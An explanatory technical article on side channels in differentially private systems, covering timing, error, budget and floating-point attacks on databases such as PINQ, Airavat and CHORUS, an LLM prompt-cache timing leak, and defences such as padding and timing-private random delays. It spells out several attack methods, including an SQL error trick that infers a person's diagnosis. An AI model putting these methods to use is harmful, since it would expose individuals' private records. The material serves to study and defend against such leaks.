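# Side channels around differentially private AI systems: can end-to-end privacy hold?

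## What does a differential privacy guarantee promise, and about what?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of randomised computations. It holds when changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result, so anyone who sees the result can learn very little about that person in particular. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2024) lists the US Census Bureau, Apple, Facebook and Google among the organisations that have since used it to open up sensitive data. Engineers also use it to train machine-learning models, usually with DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on the model and then adds noise.

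A differential privacy (DP) proof applies to a randomised computation called a mechanism, which is only one part of a working system. An AI service with a DP-trained model also takes a measurable time to answer, sends messages of a certain size, keeps recent work in memory for reuse, writes logs and returns errors. Any of these can be a side channel, which is an observable signal, other than the intended output, that depends on private data. End-to-end privacy would be a guarantee that covers everything a given observer can see. Whether a deployed AI system can have it depends on what the ordinary DP guarantee covers.

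What a DP guarantee promises also depends on whose data are at stake. An AI service holds both the records used to train the model and the prompts that users type, and people often confuse the two. A DP proof about training covers the training records but not the prompts.

### The definition

Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except for one person's data. Such datasets are neighbouring. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

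Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality holds in both directions because either dataset can be x. The number ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which one person's data can change the probability of any outcome. The limit is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The number δ (delta) is an allowance for failure. It has to be very small, because an agency that published one complete record, picked at random from a million, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of one in a million, despite fully exposing that person's record. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, give ε = 0.1 and δ = 2^−60 as examples of suitable values, but real deployments are often much looser.

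The formula also limits how reliably anyone can detect a person's record in a dataset. Suppose an analyst devises a test for whether Alice's record is present, and the test wrongly reports her as present 5% of the time when she is absent. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, calculate how often such a test can correctly report her as present. With δ = 0, the ceiling is e^ε times 5%, or just over 8% at ε = 0.5 and about 13.6% at ε = 1. By ε = 3 the ceiling has reached 100%, so this bound no longer limits the test.

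These limits hold however much the analyst already knows. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) sets out the usual threat model, in which the attacker has both neighbouring datasets and knows everything about the protocol except the random numbers and which dataset was used. But the attacker sees only the mechanism's output.

A differential privacy guarantee protects a chosen unit of data, called the privacy unit, which may be all of one user's data, one text sequence, or a single record. When Facebook released data on the web links its users had shared, the guarantee applied to single actions, such as one like or one click. Kifer and colleagues explain that a guarantee of ε = 0.001 per action gives a user with 1,000 actions something close to ε = 1 overall, and a user with 3,000 actions something close to ε = 3. Facebook set the parameter so that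 99% of users had protection comparable to a user-level guarantee, and the most active users had less protection.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that learns from heart traces held at several sites. Its stated privacy unit is one recording, which a reader could easily mistake for one patient. A patient with twenty recordings in the data has a weaker guarantee, with ε roughly twenty times larger and a larger δ.

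The guarantee also depends on whether the size of the dataset is public. Under some definitions, neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, so they have the same size. Under others, they differ by the addition or removal of a record, so the size is itself secret. Proofs can handle both, but the difference matters in practice because most programs take longer on more data, so their running time can reveal the size.

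DP limits the extra risk that comes from taking part in a study. It does not hide facts about populations. If a study finds that certain Facebook likes go with certain political views, an observer can apply the finding to anyone whose likes are public, including people who were never in the study.

### A noisy count

The simplest mechanism adds noise to a count. For example, a hospital might want to publish how many of its patients have some disease. Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most 1. This maximum change is called the sensitivity of the query. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number z to the true count, drawn with probability density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the sensitivity divided by ε. In this example, b is 1 when ε = 1.

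Suppose the true count is 100 with Alice and 99 without her. The density at any published value y is proportional to e^(−|y − 100|) with her and e^(−|y − 99|) without her. The distances from y to 100 and from y to 99 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e, which proves the guarantee. The published figure is off by more than 3 only about 5% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds on Alice's presence can guess correctly at most 73% of the time after seeing the figure.

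A hospital rarely publishes only one number, so it needs a bound on the combined privacy loss from all its releases. Composition theorems provide that bound. Under basic composition, k releases that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private, so ten counts at ε = 1 have a total ε of 10. Without a limit on the total, an analyst could ask for the same count thousands of times and average the noise away, so operators set a privacy budget and refuse queries once it runs out. For many small releases, a sharper theorem lets the total ε grow with the square root of k, in return for a somewhat larger δ. Vadhan and Wang showed that the ε values still add when an attacker interleaves questions to several interactive DP systems, using each answer to choose the next question. Such an attack is a realistic concern when separate organisations hold data on the same people.

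Under the post-processing rule, anything computed only from a DP output is as private as that output, so the hospital can round its noisy count, chart it or feed it to another program without further privacy loss. The rule no longer applies if a statistician compares each noisy count with the real one and redraws the noise whenever the error exceeds 3, because the comparison uses the raw data again. A published figure of 102.5 would then rule out a true count of 99, and therefore the possibility that Alice was absent.

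### What the observer sees

Cryptographers call everything a party receives during an exchange its view. Vadhan and Wang define DP for interactive systems by applying the inequality to the attacker's entire view rather than to any single answer. In their model, however, the view consists of the attacker's own random choices and the content and order of the messages that arrive. It leaves out when each message arrives and how large it is when sent over the network.

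An observer's view of a running system includes the output, the response time, the message size, any errors, and any log entries the observer can read. The usual DP proof covers only the output. Kifer and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the standard analysis as an idealised model in which the analyst observes nothing else.

In *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011) examined databases that answer strangers' queries over a network. A stranger who sends a query learns the answer, when it arrives, and whether the system ran the query or refused it for lack of budget. They concluded that the combination has to be differentially private, since all of it is in effect a result the system returns. Attacks on real databases support this conclusion. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization*, for example, reports perfect reconstruction of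 millions of values from a DP system released by Uber, with a privacy budget below ε = 1.

A differential privacy proof does not cover any signal that depends on the raw data other than through the private output. If the hospital's web page takes slightly longer to draw a bigger number, that delay depends only on the noisy count, so the guarantee still covers it by post-processing. The proof does not cover the time the database spends scanning patient files, which depends on the files themselves, or an error message that appears only when some patient's record is malformed.

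Random noise makes it harder to tell whether a program's running time leaks private data. Ratliff and Vadhan give a tiny program that reads a secret bit, tosses a fair coin, and returns either the bit or its opposite. The output is a fair coin toss whatever the secret, so on its own it is perfectly private (ε = 0). The program takes six steps when it returns the true bit and seven when it returns the opposite, so the running time on its own also reveals nothing. But someone who sees both can tell whether the program flipped the bit, and so recovers the secret with certainty. This happens because the running time depends on the coin toss that hides the secret, even though it doesn't depend directly on the secret. A timing analysis therefore has to check whether the running time still varies with the raw data when the output is held fixed, as it does in this program.

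The example also shows that separate proofs that the output is private and that the timing is private don't guarantee that the two are private together. Their guarantees can be added only when the randomness in the output is independent of the randomness in the timing, or when the proof treats the two jointly. A few recent systems have proofs that extend to running time, such as *MammothDP* (2026), a method for training decision trees privately, though its proof assumes an idealised machine.

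### Alice and the slow query

The hospital again releases its count with ε = 1, but this time Alice's file is unusually long, and the query always runs noticeably slower when her record is present. Let S be the set of all views in which the reply comes late. The probability of S is 1 with Alice in the data and 0 without her, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Whatever the value of ε, δ has to be 1. Every computation satisfies the definition with δ = 1, including one that prints the patient list, so the joint view of the count and the response time has no meaningful guarantee. The proof about the Laplace-noised count alone is still correct.

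Real timings are noisier than that. Suppose the reply is slow 90% of the time when Alice is present and 10% of the time when she is absent. The reply time then behaves like randomised response, a survey technique in which people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with some fixed probability and otherwise give the opposite answer. Randomised response is exactly ε-private when the probability of a truthful answer is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Here that probability is 0.9, so ε = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the delay is independent of the noise in the count, composition gives a total ε of 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 for one query, but the hospital records only 1.

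Privacy losses from the readings add up as they do for any other releases, so five independent readings add 5 × ln 9, or about 11, to the privacy loss from the counts themselves. An observer who takes a majority vote over the five is right about 99% of the time, compared with at most 73% from a single count at ε = 1. If all five replies are slow, the odds that Alice is in the data rise by a factor of 9^5, or 59,049.

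The independence assumption could fail in the hospital's favour, since a congested network might delay all five replies at once, and the five readings would then reveal less than five independent ones. The 90% figure is less trustworthy than the independence assumption. In practice it would come from an experiment, which measures only how well one attacker did. Another attacker with a better clock might reach 99%, which would add ln 99, about 4.6, to the privacy loss per reading. Kifer and colleagues note that, in general, tests can refute a claim of DP but cannot establish one. A proper ε for the joint view needs a bound on the timing, and the hospital has none.

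### Three observers, and one leak that needs no inference

A view belongs to somebody, and an AI service has at least three kinds of observer worth keeping apart.

A customer who sees only the replies to their own requests, and how fast they come, can still learn about other customers' prompts. Many providers store intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way, which makes the later reply start sooner. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that an attacker can send guesses and time the responses to find out whether other users recently sent the same words. However carefully the provider applied DP in training, the guarantee does not cover this leak, because it exposes prompts rather than training data.

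Someone on the network, perhaps an internet provider or whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi, sees encrypted traffic between the user and the service. Encryption hides the words in the messages but does not by itself hide their length or timing.

The operator, or an insider working there, may see nearly everything, and whether DP protects people from them depends on its form. In the central model, a trusted curator holds the raw data and adds noise before releasing results, so the guarantee protects people from those who see the results but not from the curator. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the curator never receives the raw data, but this usually causes a large loss of accuracy. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes a public register in which organisations would list the actors in a deployment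 and the trust they place in each. Some operators try to limit their own access with confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware shields from the host, but *SNPeek* (2025) notes that the threat model of these machines excludes side channels, leaving developers to handle them.

The heart-trace system's developers, for example, specify which observers they rely on DP to protect against: a curious participant who studies the shared model, and an outsider who queries the released model to learn whether a given recording was in the training data. They explicitly treat attacks on the deployed device while it is answering queries as out of scope.

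All the leaks so far require some inference, such as inferring Alice's presence from a delay or a shared prompt from a fast reply, but direct exposure does not. It happens when a system stores or sends private data where an unauthorised party can read them, as when a chatbot's prompts end up in a log file that a contractor can open, or an intruder copies the database from the server. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "privacy hazards" for the wider set of pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

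The distinction matters because the repairs have little in common. If the hospital's software also writes the name of every matching patient to a debugging log, padding each query to the same length won't keep Alice's name out of the log. The hospital has to stop logging the names or control who can read them, and changing ε won't fix the leak.

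## How did side channels break differentially private databases?

The first general-purpose DP databases accepted queries from analysts the data's owners did not trust. PINQ, released in 2009, took queries written in C#, and Airavat, released a year later, ran analysts' Java programs over large datasets. Both added noise to their answers and enforced a privacy budget. In 2011 Haeberlen and colleagues showed that a hostile analyst could still learn facts about individuals from either system. Researchers have since broken other DP systems by exploiting database errors, the rounding of random numbers and the time a computer takes to generate noise.

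Some of these attacks worked because the observer saw a signal that the privacy theorem did not cover, such as a delay. Others worked because the code did not compute what the theorem described. Neither kind refuted the theorem. Hiding the signal and correcting the calculation are separate repairs, and a database with both problems needs both.

### Attacks through time, state and budget

PINQ and Airavat run a piece of the analyst's code on each record, combine the results and add noise. In the timing attack, that code returns zero for every record but pauses when it finds a particular person's record. The true total is zero whether or not that person is in the data, so the noisy total reveals nothing, but a late reply reveals that the person is there. Haeberlen and colleagues imagine a query to a film-ratings database that takes an hour if John Doe has watched adult films and under a second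 otherwise.

They ran a query of this kind on web-server logs, using an ordinary language runtime with no protection. It took 1.6 seconds when the target was in the data and 0.3 seconds when the target was not, while repeated runs on the same data varied by only about 150 microseconds. Limiting the time spent on each record is not enough to stop this, because the attacker's code can fill the computer's memory and slow down the work that follows. The theorem about the noisy total and the code that computed it were both correct, but information leaked through the query's running time, which the theorem did not cover.

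The state attack changes the answer itself. The analyst's code sets a shared variable when it finds the target's record, and from then on returns 1 for every record instead of 0. Suppose Alice's record is number 2,000 of 10,000. The true total is 8,001 with her in the data and 0 without her. The system adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1, on the assumption that each person's record affects only its own result. The shared variable makes that assumption false, so in this case the code does not meet the theorem's conditions.

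In the budget attack, the analyst's code runs an extra query, which uses some of the privacy budget, only if it finds the target. The analyst then checks how much budget is left. PINQ was vulnerable because it calculated how much budget a query used while running it, so the amount could depend on the data. The noisy answer was still private, but the remaining budget was a second output that the proof did not cover.

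The version of PINQ that Haeberlen and colleagues tested was vulnerable to all three attacks. Its designer had foreseen the problem and left a place in the software for a filter that would clean up analysts' code, but had not supplied the filter. The download page warned against using PINQ "in the wild". Airavat handled the privacy budget better because it fixed how much each query would use before running it. It also blocked shared variables, but it rejected the whole query as "not differentially private" whenever the code tried to change one. An attacker could write code that tried this only if it found John Doe, and learn from the rejection that he was in the data.

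Airavat's developers knew that running time could leak information, but said the leak was very slow. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that this may be tolerable when analysts are careless but honest, but a hostile analyst needs only one bit if that bit answers a question about John Doe. Their own system, Fuzz, uses padding, which makes the processing of each record take a fixed time.

### The attack on CHORUS

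Later systems gave analysts much less freedom. CHORUS, which Uber released as open-source software, accepts only a restricted form of SQL, the standard language for database queries. It rewrites each query to add noise and passes it to an ordinary database. Analysts cannot submit their own programs, so the attacks on PINQ and Airavat do not work on CHORUS.

*Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (Boenisch, Munz and colleagues, 2021) describes another attack, which exploits the way databases check conditions. When a query lists several conditions that must all hold, the database stops checking a record as soon as one of them fails. An attacker can therefore ask for a count of people who have a certain social security number, have a certain disease, and satisfy sqrt(age − 1000) = 1. The last condition requires the square root of a negative number, since nobody is over 1,000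 years old. The database reaches it only if the person with that social security number has the disease. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, then stop with an error, so the attacker can tell whether the person has the disease by whether the query fails.

The same trick works with query time. When a query joins two tables and the first is empty, the database skips reading the second. The attacker makes the second table slow to read and arranges for the first to contain a row only if the target has the disease, so a slow query reveals the diagnosis. A delay of a few tens of milliseconds is detectable over a network.

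The noise gives no protection against either method, because the attacker never uses the noisy count. The attacker can therefore ask for as much noise as possible, so that each query uses very little of the privacy budget. In the researchers' version of CHORUS, a budget of ε = 1 allowed ten million queries at ε = 0.0000001 each. Knowing only that one column held unique user IDs, they guessed IDs until they found real ones. They then asked for the length of each person's last name and worked out its letters one at a time. Attacks of this kind reconstructed millions of values with a total ε below 1. A minimum ε per query would limit the damage but not remove the leak. With a minimum of 0.001, the same budget would still allow 1,000 exact yes-or-no answers.

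The theorem about the noisy counts was again correct, but it did not model the errors and delays that the observer saw. The result is limited evidence about Uber, because Uber had published a library without a budget manager and the researchers built the rest of the system themselves, including the part that passed database errors back to the analyst. They say their results may not apply to the version Uber ran internally, which Uber told them it no longer used. Their test data were public or synthetic. They think malicious use was very unlikely, since the analysts who had access were employees of the company responsible for the data.

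CHORUS also had a cruder flaw. A query that selected a column returned the raw values without noise. The flaw came from a feature that let operators mark some columns as public, but CHORUS left out the noise even when operators had marked none.

A stricter design lets analysts choose only from a menu of built-in analyses, which rules out most of the attacks that need custom code. *PSI (Ψ)* (Gaboardi, Honaker and colleagues, 2018) took this approach in a system for social scientists. Some risk remains if analysts can transform the data first. For example, a transformation could delete everyone with a certain disease whenever John Doe is absent, so even a very noisy count would show whether he was in the data. PSI therefore allows only transformations that treat each record separately, written in a limited language.

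### Gaps in the noise

A database that hides delays and errors can still leak data if its noise is faulty. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, attacked PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT through the final digits of their answers. The attack worked on Fuzz and GUPT even though they had been designed to resist timing attacks.

Suppose the noise added to a count is always an even number. An observer who knows that the true count is either 99 or 100 can tell which it is by checking whether the published figure is odd or even, however large the noise. Real noise generators have a subtler version of this defect. Computers usually store a number in 64 bits, so they can represent only some real numbers. The standard method of making Laplace noise picks a random fraction from an evenly spaced grid, takes its logarithm and multiplies by the scale b.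 After rounding, some representable values come up too often and others never do.

The gaps leak information because adding the noise to 1 instead of 0 shifts them, so neighbouring datasets can produce different sets of outputs. Mironov gives an example with ε = 1/3, in which the published value 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² can occur only if the true count is 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² only if it is 0. In his tests on these two counts, with b up to 3, a single answer ruled out the wrong count at least 35% of the time.

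More noise did not solve the problem. Even at ε = 0.000001, one answer ruled out the wrong count almost 40% of the time when the possible true counts were 100 and 101. If each answer rules out a wrong count with probability 0.4, that count survives ten answers only about 0.6% of the time. Mironov used this flaw to rebuild a PINQ database of 18,000 records. He asked how many records began with each possible character, found the exact counts by elimination, and extended each prefix one character at a time. The attack took fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below 0.000001.

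The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes noise that can take any real value, but the code's noise could not, so the proof did not apply to the code. The mechanism also relies on a limit on how much one person can change the answer before noise is added, and rounding can break that limit. Mironov constructed a sum of about a billion numbers in which raising one number by 1 changed the computer's total by 129, because the computer rounded away a billion tiny subtractions.

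His fix, the snapping mechanism, rounds the answer to a coarse grid after adding the noise. The order matters because if the system rounds only the noise, two true answers that differ by less than the grid spacing produce separate sets of outputs, and a single query tells them apart. Snapping has a privacy proof that accounts for the computer's arithmetic, but it makes answers somewhat less accurate.

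Private training of machine-learning models mostly uses Gaussian noise, which computers generate differently. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise. One common method turns two random fractions into two noise values, s₁ and s₂. Because the fractions are multiples of 1/R, e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2) × R² must be a whole number, apart from rounding error. The attacker subtracts each candidate true answer from the published figures and checks whether the remaining noise passes this test.

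The attack worked on the generators in NumPy and PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries, and a variant worked on the one in the Go programming language. When the Go generator supplied the noise for a private count, the attacker could make a guess at least 76% of the time, and at least 99% of those guesses were right. The researchers also attacked DP-SGD in a setting where a central server receives noisy model updates from each participant. The server tried to tell whether a batch of handwritten digits included one particular image. It succeeded up to 92.56% of the time when the other images all showed a different digit from the target, but did no better than chance when the target resembled the rest of the batch. Success rose as the noise grew, although in theory more noise should lower it. The maintainers of Opacus, the DP training library the researchers tested, proposed a fix after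 hearing of the attack.

### Noise that takes time

One remedy for the gaps is to use only whole-number noise, which a computer can represent exactly. Canonne and colleagues developed a Gaussian version in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020). Their method builds on a procedure that draws a random whole number by tossing a biased coin until it comes up heads and counting the failures. Large noise values need many tosses and take longer to produce, so an observer who times the procedure can estimate the size of the noise, though not its sign. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's DP library, which used a different procedure that also took longer to reach large values.

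The code here drew its noise from the right distribution, but the theorem did not model an observer who sees the running time as well as the output. As in Ratliff and Vadhan's coin-toss program, the leak comes from seeing the two together. Canonne and colleagues had noted that their method might leak through timing. They thought the delay came from discarding unsuitable candidates, which reveals nothing about the value finally chosen, but Jin and colleagues traced the leak to the coin tossing.

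They tested the leak on a sum of credit amounts from 1,000 records, protected by Google's library. The attacker saw the noisy sum and the running time, and had to decide whether one person's record held 5,000 credits or none. The attacker was right 69.15% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65% of the time at larger values of ε, compared with 50% for random guessing. These rates don't show that the running time helped, because an attacker could do about as well using only the noisy sum. Picking whichever of the two possible true sums was closer to the noisy sum would be right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), which is 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10.

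The better evidence is their direct measurement of the noise generators, where the average running time rose linearly with the size of the noise. An attacker who could read that size exactly would pick the right total almost every time, even at a very small ε. In practice the difference is only microseconds, so a slow or variable query can hide it. The attack also works poorly on DP-SGD, which draws thousands of noise values at once. Even so, *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) still lists rounding and variable running time among the ways DP software can leak.

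### What remote access removes

Keeping the analyst off the machine is a partial defense against side channels in DP databases. Haeberlen and colleagues regard these channels as essentially impossible to eliminate if an attacker can run programs on the same computer, because processor load, disk activity and cache contents all leak information. An analyst who can only send queries over a network cannot observe those directly, or measure the machine's power use or electromagnetic radiation. Kifer and colleagues make the same argument and name execution time as the significant channel that remains.

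Later attacks also used error messages, refusals and the final digits of answers, all of which reach a remote analyst. Message length can matter too. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) describes a DP system in which the size of an intermediate message changed with a single input. The network does not blur timing enough to make it safe. Boenisch and colleagues also attacked Diffix, a commercial system that adds noise but does not offer a DP guarantee, from a machine with a 15-millisecond round trip to the server. Queries about people in the database took about 27 milliseconds longer on average than queries about people who were not. With 100 queries per person, they classified all 200 targets correctly in about 100 minutes. The delay came from a progress message that Diffix sent only when a query had found something, so a single query would have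 been enough for anyone who looked at the message.

The reply also assumes that the attacker is remote. Jin and colleagues point out that a DP system may run in a cloud data centre, where an attacker could rent space on the same physical machine or be the cloud provider.

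## Can running time be brought inside the guarantee?

The hospital in the earlier example could not state a total ε for its count and response time together, because nothing limited how much one patient's record could change the response time. The hospital could make every query take the same time, or it could add a random delay long enough to hide any one patient's effect. Random delays protect the response time the way DP protects the count, by adding noise. This approach now has a formal definition and proofs that some useful programs satisfy it, although the proofs use simplified models of a computer.

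### Making every run take the same time

Constant-time code performs the same steps in the same order whatever the data. It reads every record, computes both branches of every condition and keeps the result it needs. This extra work makes it slower. *MammothDP*, the system for training decision trees, uses constant-time code that takes 1.6 to 69.4 times as long as the ordinary version of the same algorithm. Another drawback, which Ratliff and Vadhan point out, is that no program can read an unlimited number of records in a fixed time, so the operator has to discard records beyond some number or publish a ceiling on the dataset's size.

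Padding to the worst case leaves the code unchanged and delays each reply until a deadline by which the query would have finished on any dataset. This is easier to add to existing software, but every query then takes as long as the slowest one possible. In *Using Differential Privacy to Efficiently Mitigate Side Channels in Distributed Analytics*, Xu, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2018) estimated the effect of padding on a query that matched 74 million taxi trips to 2 million customers and then to 11,000 places. The first match produced 1.5 million rows, but it would have produced 148 trillion if every trip had matched every customer. Padding each step to its maximum size would have increased the work by about 13 orders of magnitude.

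Some programs have no maximum running time. Rejection sampling, a common way to draw noise from a complicated distribution, makes random proposals until it accepts one, which could take any number of rounds. Suppose each round succeeds with probability 0.5 on one dataset and 0.4 on its neighbour. A run of exactly 20 rounds is then about 26 times more likely on the neighbour, and the ratio grows by a fifth with every further round. Awan and Rao (2021), in *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling*, proved that with δ = 0 the running time is not differentially private for any finite ε unless the acceptance rate is the same for every dataset. A small δ can cover part of this leakage, since such long runs are rare.

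One of their remedies is to fix the number of rounds in advance. If each round has at least a 40% chance of success, the chance that all 28 rounds fail and the program has to return something else is below one in a million. If the program instead stopped at the first success, it would need only 2.5 rounds on average for the slower dataset.

Predictive padding avoids making every reply wait as long as the slowest one. The system sends each reply after a fixed delay, say one second. If a query takes longer than that, the system doubles the delay and keeps the longer one from then on. Starting at one second, the delay passes an hour after 12 doublings, so an observer learns only when those few doublings happened. This works well for limiting the total amount of information that leaks, but it does not provide DP. If a query takes 0.99 seconds without Alice's record and 1.01 seconds with it, the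 reply comes after one second in the first case and two in the second, so a single observation reveals whether she is in the data.

### Timing privacy

Haeberlen and colleagues suggested random delays in 2011, but did not define what it would mean for a running time to be private or say how long the delays should be. Ratliff and Vadhan did both in 2024. In their definition, a program M with running time T is (ε, δ)-timing-private if

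Pr[T(x) ∈ S | M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(x′) ∈ S | M(x′) = y] + δ

for all neighbouring datasets x and x′, every set S of running times, and every output y that both datasets can produce. The inequality must also hold whatever state the machine is in when each run begins.

Conditioning on the output exposes the leak in the coin-toss program described earlier. Once the output is fixed, the program's running time reveals the secret bit, so its timing guarantee has δ = 1.

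A program whose output is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and whose timing is (ε₂, δ₂)-private gives a joint guarantee of (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂) for an observer who sees both. This follows from basic composition, with the output as the first release and the time, given that output, as the second. Keeping the two guarantees separate is useful because lowering ε₁ makes the answer less accurate, while lowering ε₂ only makes the user wait longer.

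To achieve timing privacy, a programmer first needs a bound on how much one record can change the running time when the output stays the same. Ratliff and Vadhan call a program with such a bound timing-stable. For example, a program that adds up a list might spend three steps on each record, so adding or removing one record changes its time by three steps. For a longer calculation, the programmer can add the bounds for each stage, provided one record also has a limited effect on what each stage passes to the next. The noise generator needs a bound too, because some generators take longer to produce large values. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* describes "time-oblivious" generators, whose running time does not depend on the value they draw.

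The last stage only waits for a random time matched to the total bound. For the adding program, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Ratliff and Vadhan's formula gives an average wait of about 90 steps, plus about 650 steps to generate the delay itself. Neither number depends on how many records there are. Worst-case padding for up to a billion records would take three billion steps.

The method works only for programs whose running time grows at most in proportion to the number of records. Each record can add at most t steps, so a dataset of n records can take at most n × t steps longer than an empty one. Sorting exceeds this limit on large datasets, which rules out the usual way of computing a private median when the dataset has no size limit.

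The other restriction is that post-processing can break timing privacy. A program that prints the raw data has perfect timing privacy, because its running time adds nothing to what the output already reveals. If a later step deletes the output, the running time may still reveal the data. The joint guarantee avoids this problem because it applies ordinary DP to the output and running time as a pair.

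### Noise that can only be positive

Ordinary Laplace noise is negative half the time, but a computer cannot send a reply before it has finished the calculation. Shifting the noise upward makes negative values very rare, and any that remain can be set to zero. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* gives a proof for message lengths, which padding can only increase, and the same argument works for time.

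Let Δ be the most that one record can change the running time. The system draws η from the Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε and waits for τ + η before replying, or replies immediately if τ + η is negative. If it could wait for a negative time, its reply time would be the true running time plus τ and Laplace noise, and so would satisfy ε-DP with δ = 0.

The real machine differs from this one only when η falls below −τ, which happens with probability h = ½e^(−τε/Δ). Switching from the real machine to the ideal one therefore changes the probability of any set of reply times by at most h. For any such set S, write R for the real machine's reply time and I for the ideal one's. Then

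Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[I(x) ∈ S] + h ≤ e^ε · Pr[I(x′) ∈ S] + h ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)h.

The real machine is therefore (ε, δ)-private with δ = (1 + e^ε)h. Solving for the shift gives

τ = (Δ/ε) · ln((1 + e^ε)/(2δ)).

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, if one record can change the running time by at most 1 millisecond, the scale is 2 milliseconds and the logarithm is about 14.1, so the shift is about 28 milliseconds. A more careful proof in the same paper reduces the shift to about 27 milliseconds. If the hospital releases its count with ε = 1 after this delay, the count and the response time together satisfy ε = 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The hospital has to deduct all of that from its privacy budget.

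The shift depends mostly on Δ and ε. Making δ a thousand times smaller raises it only from 28 to 42 milliseconds, but reducing ε to 0.1 raises it to about 139 milliseconds. The shift is also proportional to Δ, so the hostile query in which John Doe's record adds an hour would need an average delay of about 28 hours. Random delays are therefore practical only when the operator controls the code.

### When the dataset's size must stay secret

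A random delay always leaves δ above zero. The fastest possible reply for one dataset may be too fast for a neighbouring dataset that takes a millisecond longer, so an observer who sees that reply time can rule out the neighbour. If the dataset's size has a public ceiling, the operator can reach δ = 0 by padding every run to the slowest time for that ceiling. It was unclear what was possible without a ceiling until Ratliff and Vadhan (2025) worked out the limits in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*.

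Their impossibility proof uses the fact that, when δ = 0, any combination of output and running time that can occur on one dataset must also be possible on its neighbours and so, one record at a time, on every dataset. A program usually finishes quickly on an empty dataset, so it must sometimes finish just as quickly on a billion records and return one of the few answers it could have given for the empty dataset. Such an answer is useless if the program is meant to estimate the number of records.

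How often this must happen depends on the computer, because the probability cannot be lower than the smallest nonzero probability the program can generate in that short time. If randomness comes only from fair coin tosses and the program has time for 20 of them, that minimum is about one in a million, however large the dataset grows. If the program can look up the number of records n in one step and draw a random number from a range that large, the minimum can shrink in proportion to a power of 1/n.

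Ratliff and Vadhan also showed how to build programs that match these limits. Each program privately tests whether the dataset is larger than some threshold, doubling the threshold until the answer is no. It then cuts the dataset to the estimated size and runs an ordinary padded program with that estimate as the maximum size. On a machine whose only randomness is coin tosses, the result can be as close to the padded program's as the designer likes, but a constant chance of error remains. On the stronger machine, the chance of error shrinks as the dataset grows. There, they estimate the size by flipping a biased coin until it succeeds and reporting the number of flips. The output then determines the running time, so timing the program reveals nothing new.

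This construction also lifts the restriction on slow programs, because the padded program inside it may sort the data. The errors are unavoidable only if δ must be 0. An operator who accepts δ = 10⁻⁶ can add a random delay to programs such as sums and counts and keep their usual accuracy.

### A proof for private decision trees

*MammothDP* applies timing privacy to a complete algorithm for training boosted decision trees, a common machine-learning method for tables of data. Each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The training runs inside trusted hardware on a server whose operator may be hostile. The paper first attacks the algorithm it builds on, which adds noise to its trees and has a guarantee of ε = 0.1. Timing the training revealed one extra record 29% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. At that false-alarm rate, with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the detection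 rate should be no higher than about 0.22%.

The attack shows that the leak exists but probably overstates its size in normal use. Each training set had about three records, so one more record added a large share of the work, and each model had 30,000 trees. With 100,000 records, ordinary variation in running time would probably hide much more of the difference.

MammothDP's code reads every record in a fixed order, visits every branch of every tree, and uses constant-time arithmetic and noise generators. The running time still depends on the number of records. To protect that number, the people who supply the data add dummy records until the total equals the true number plus Gaussian noise and a margin of two standard deviations. Padding to a fixed size would not be enough, because DP has to hold for any pair of neighbouring datasets, including a pair larger than that size. At ε = 0.001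 and δ = 10⁻¹¹, the standard deviation is 5,013 records, so a dataset of 120,000 grows by about 8% on average. The noisy total falls below the true number about 2% of the time, and some real records are then left out.

In the proof, the total number of steps is K + k × (noisy number of records), where K and k depend only on the number and depth of the trees. With 6,000 trees of depth two, the system's default, each record adds about 400 million steps. Because the running time depends on the data only through the noisy number, it reveals nothing beyond that number. The developers left the small extra privacy loss from the noisy number out of the ε values in their experiments.

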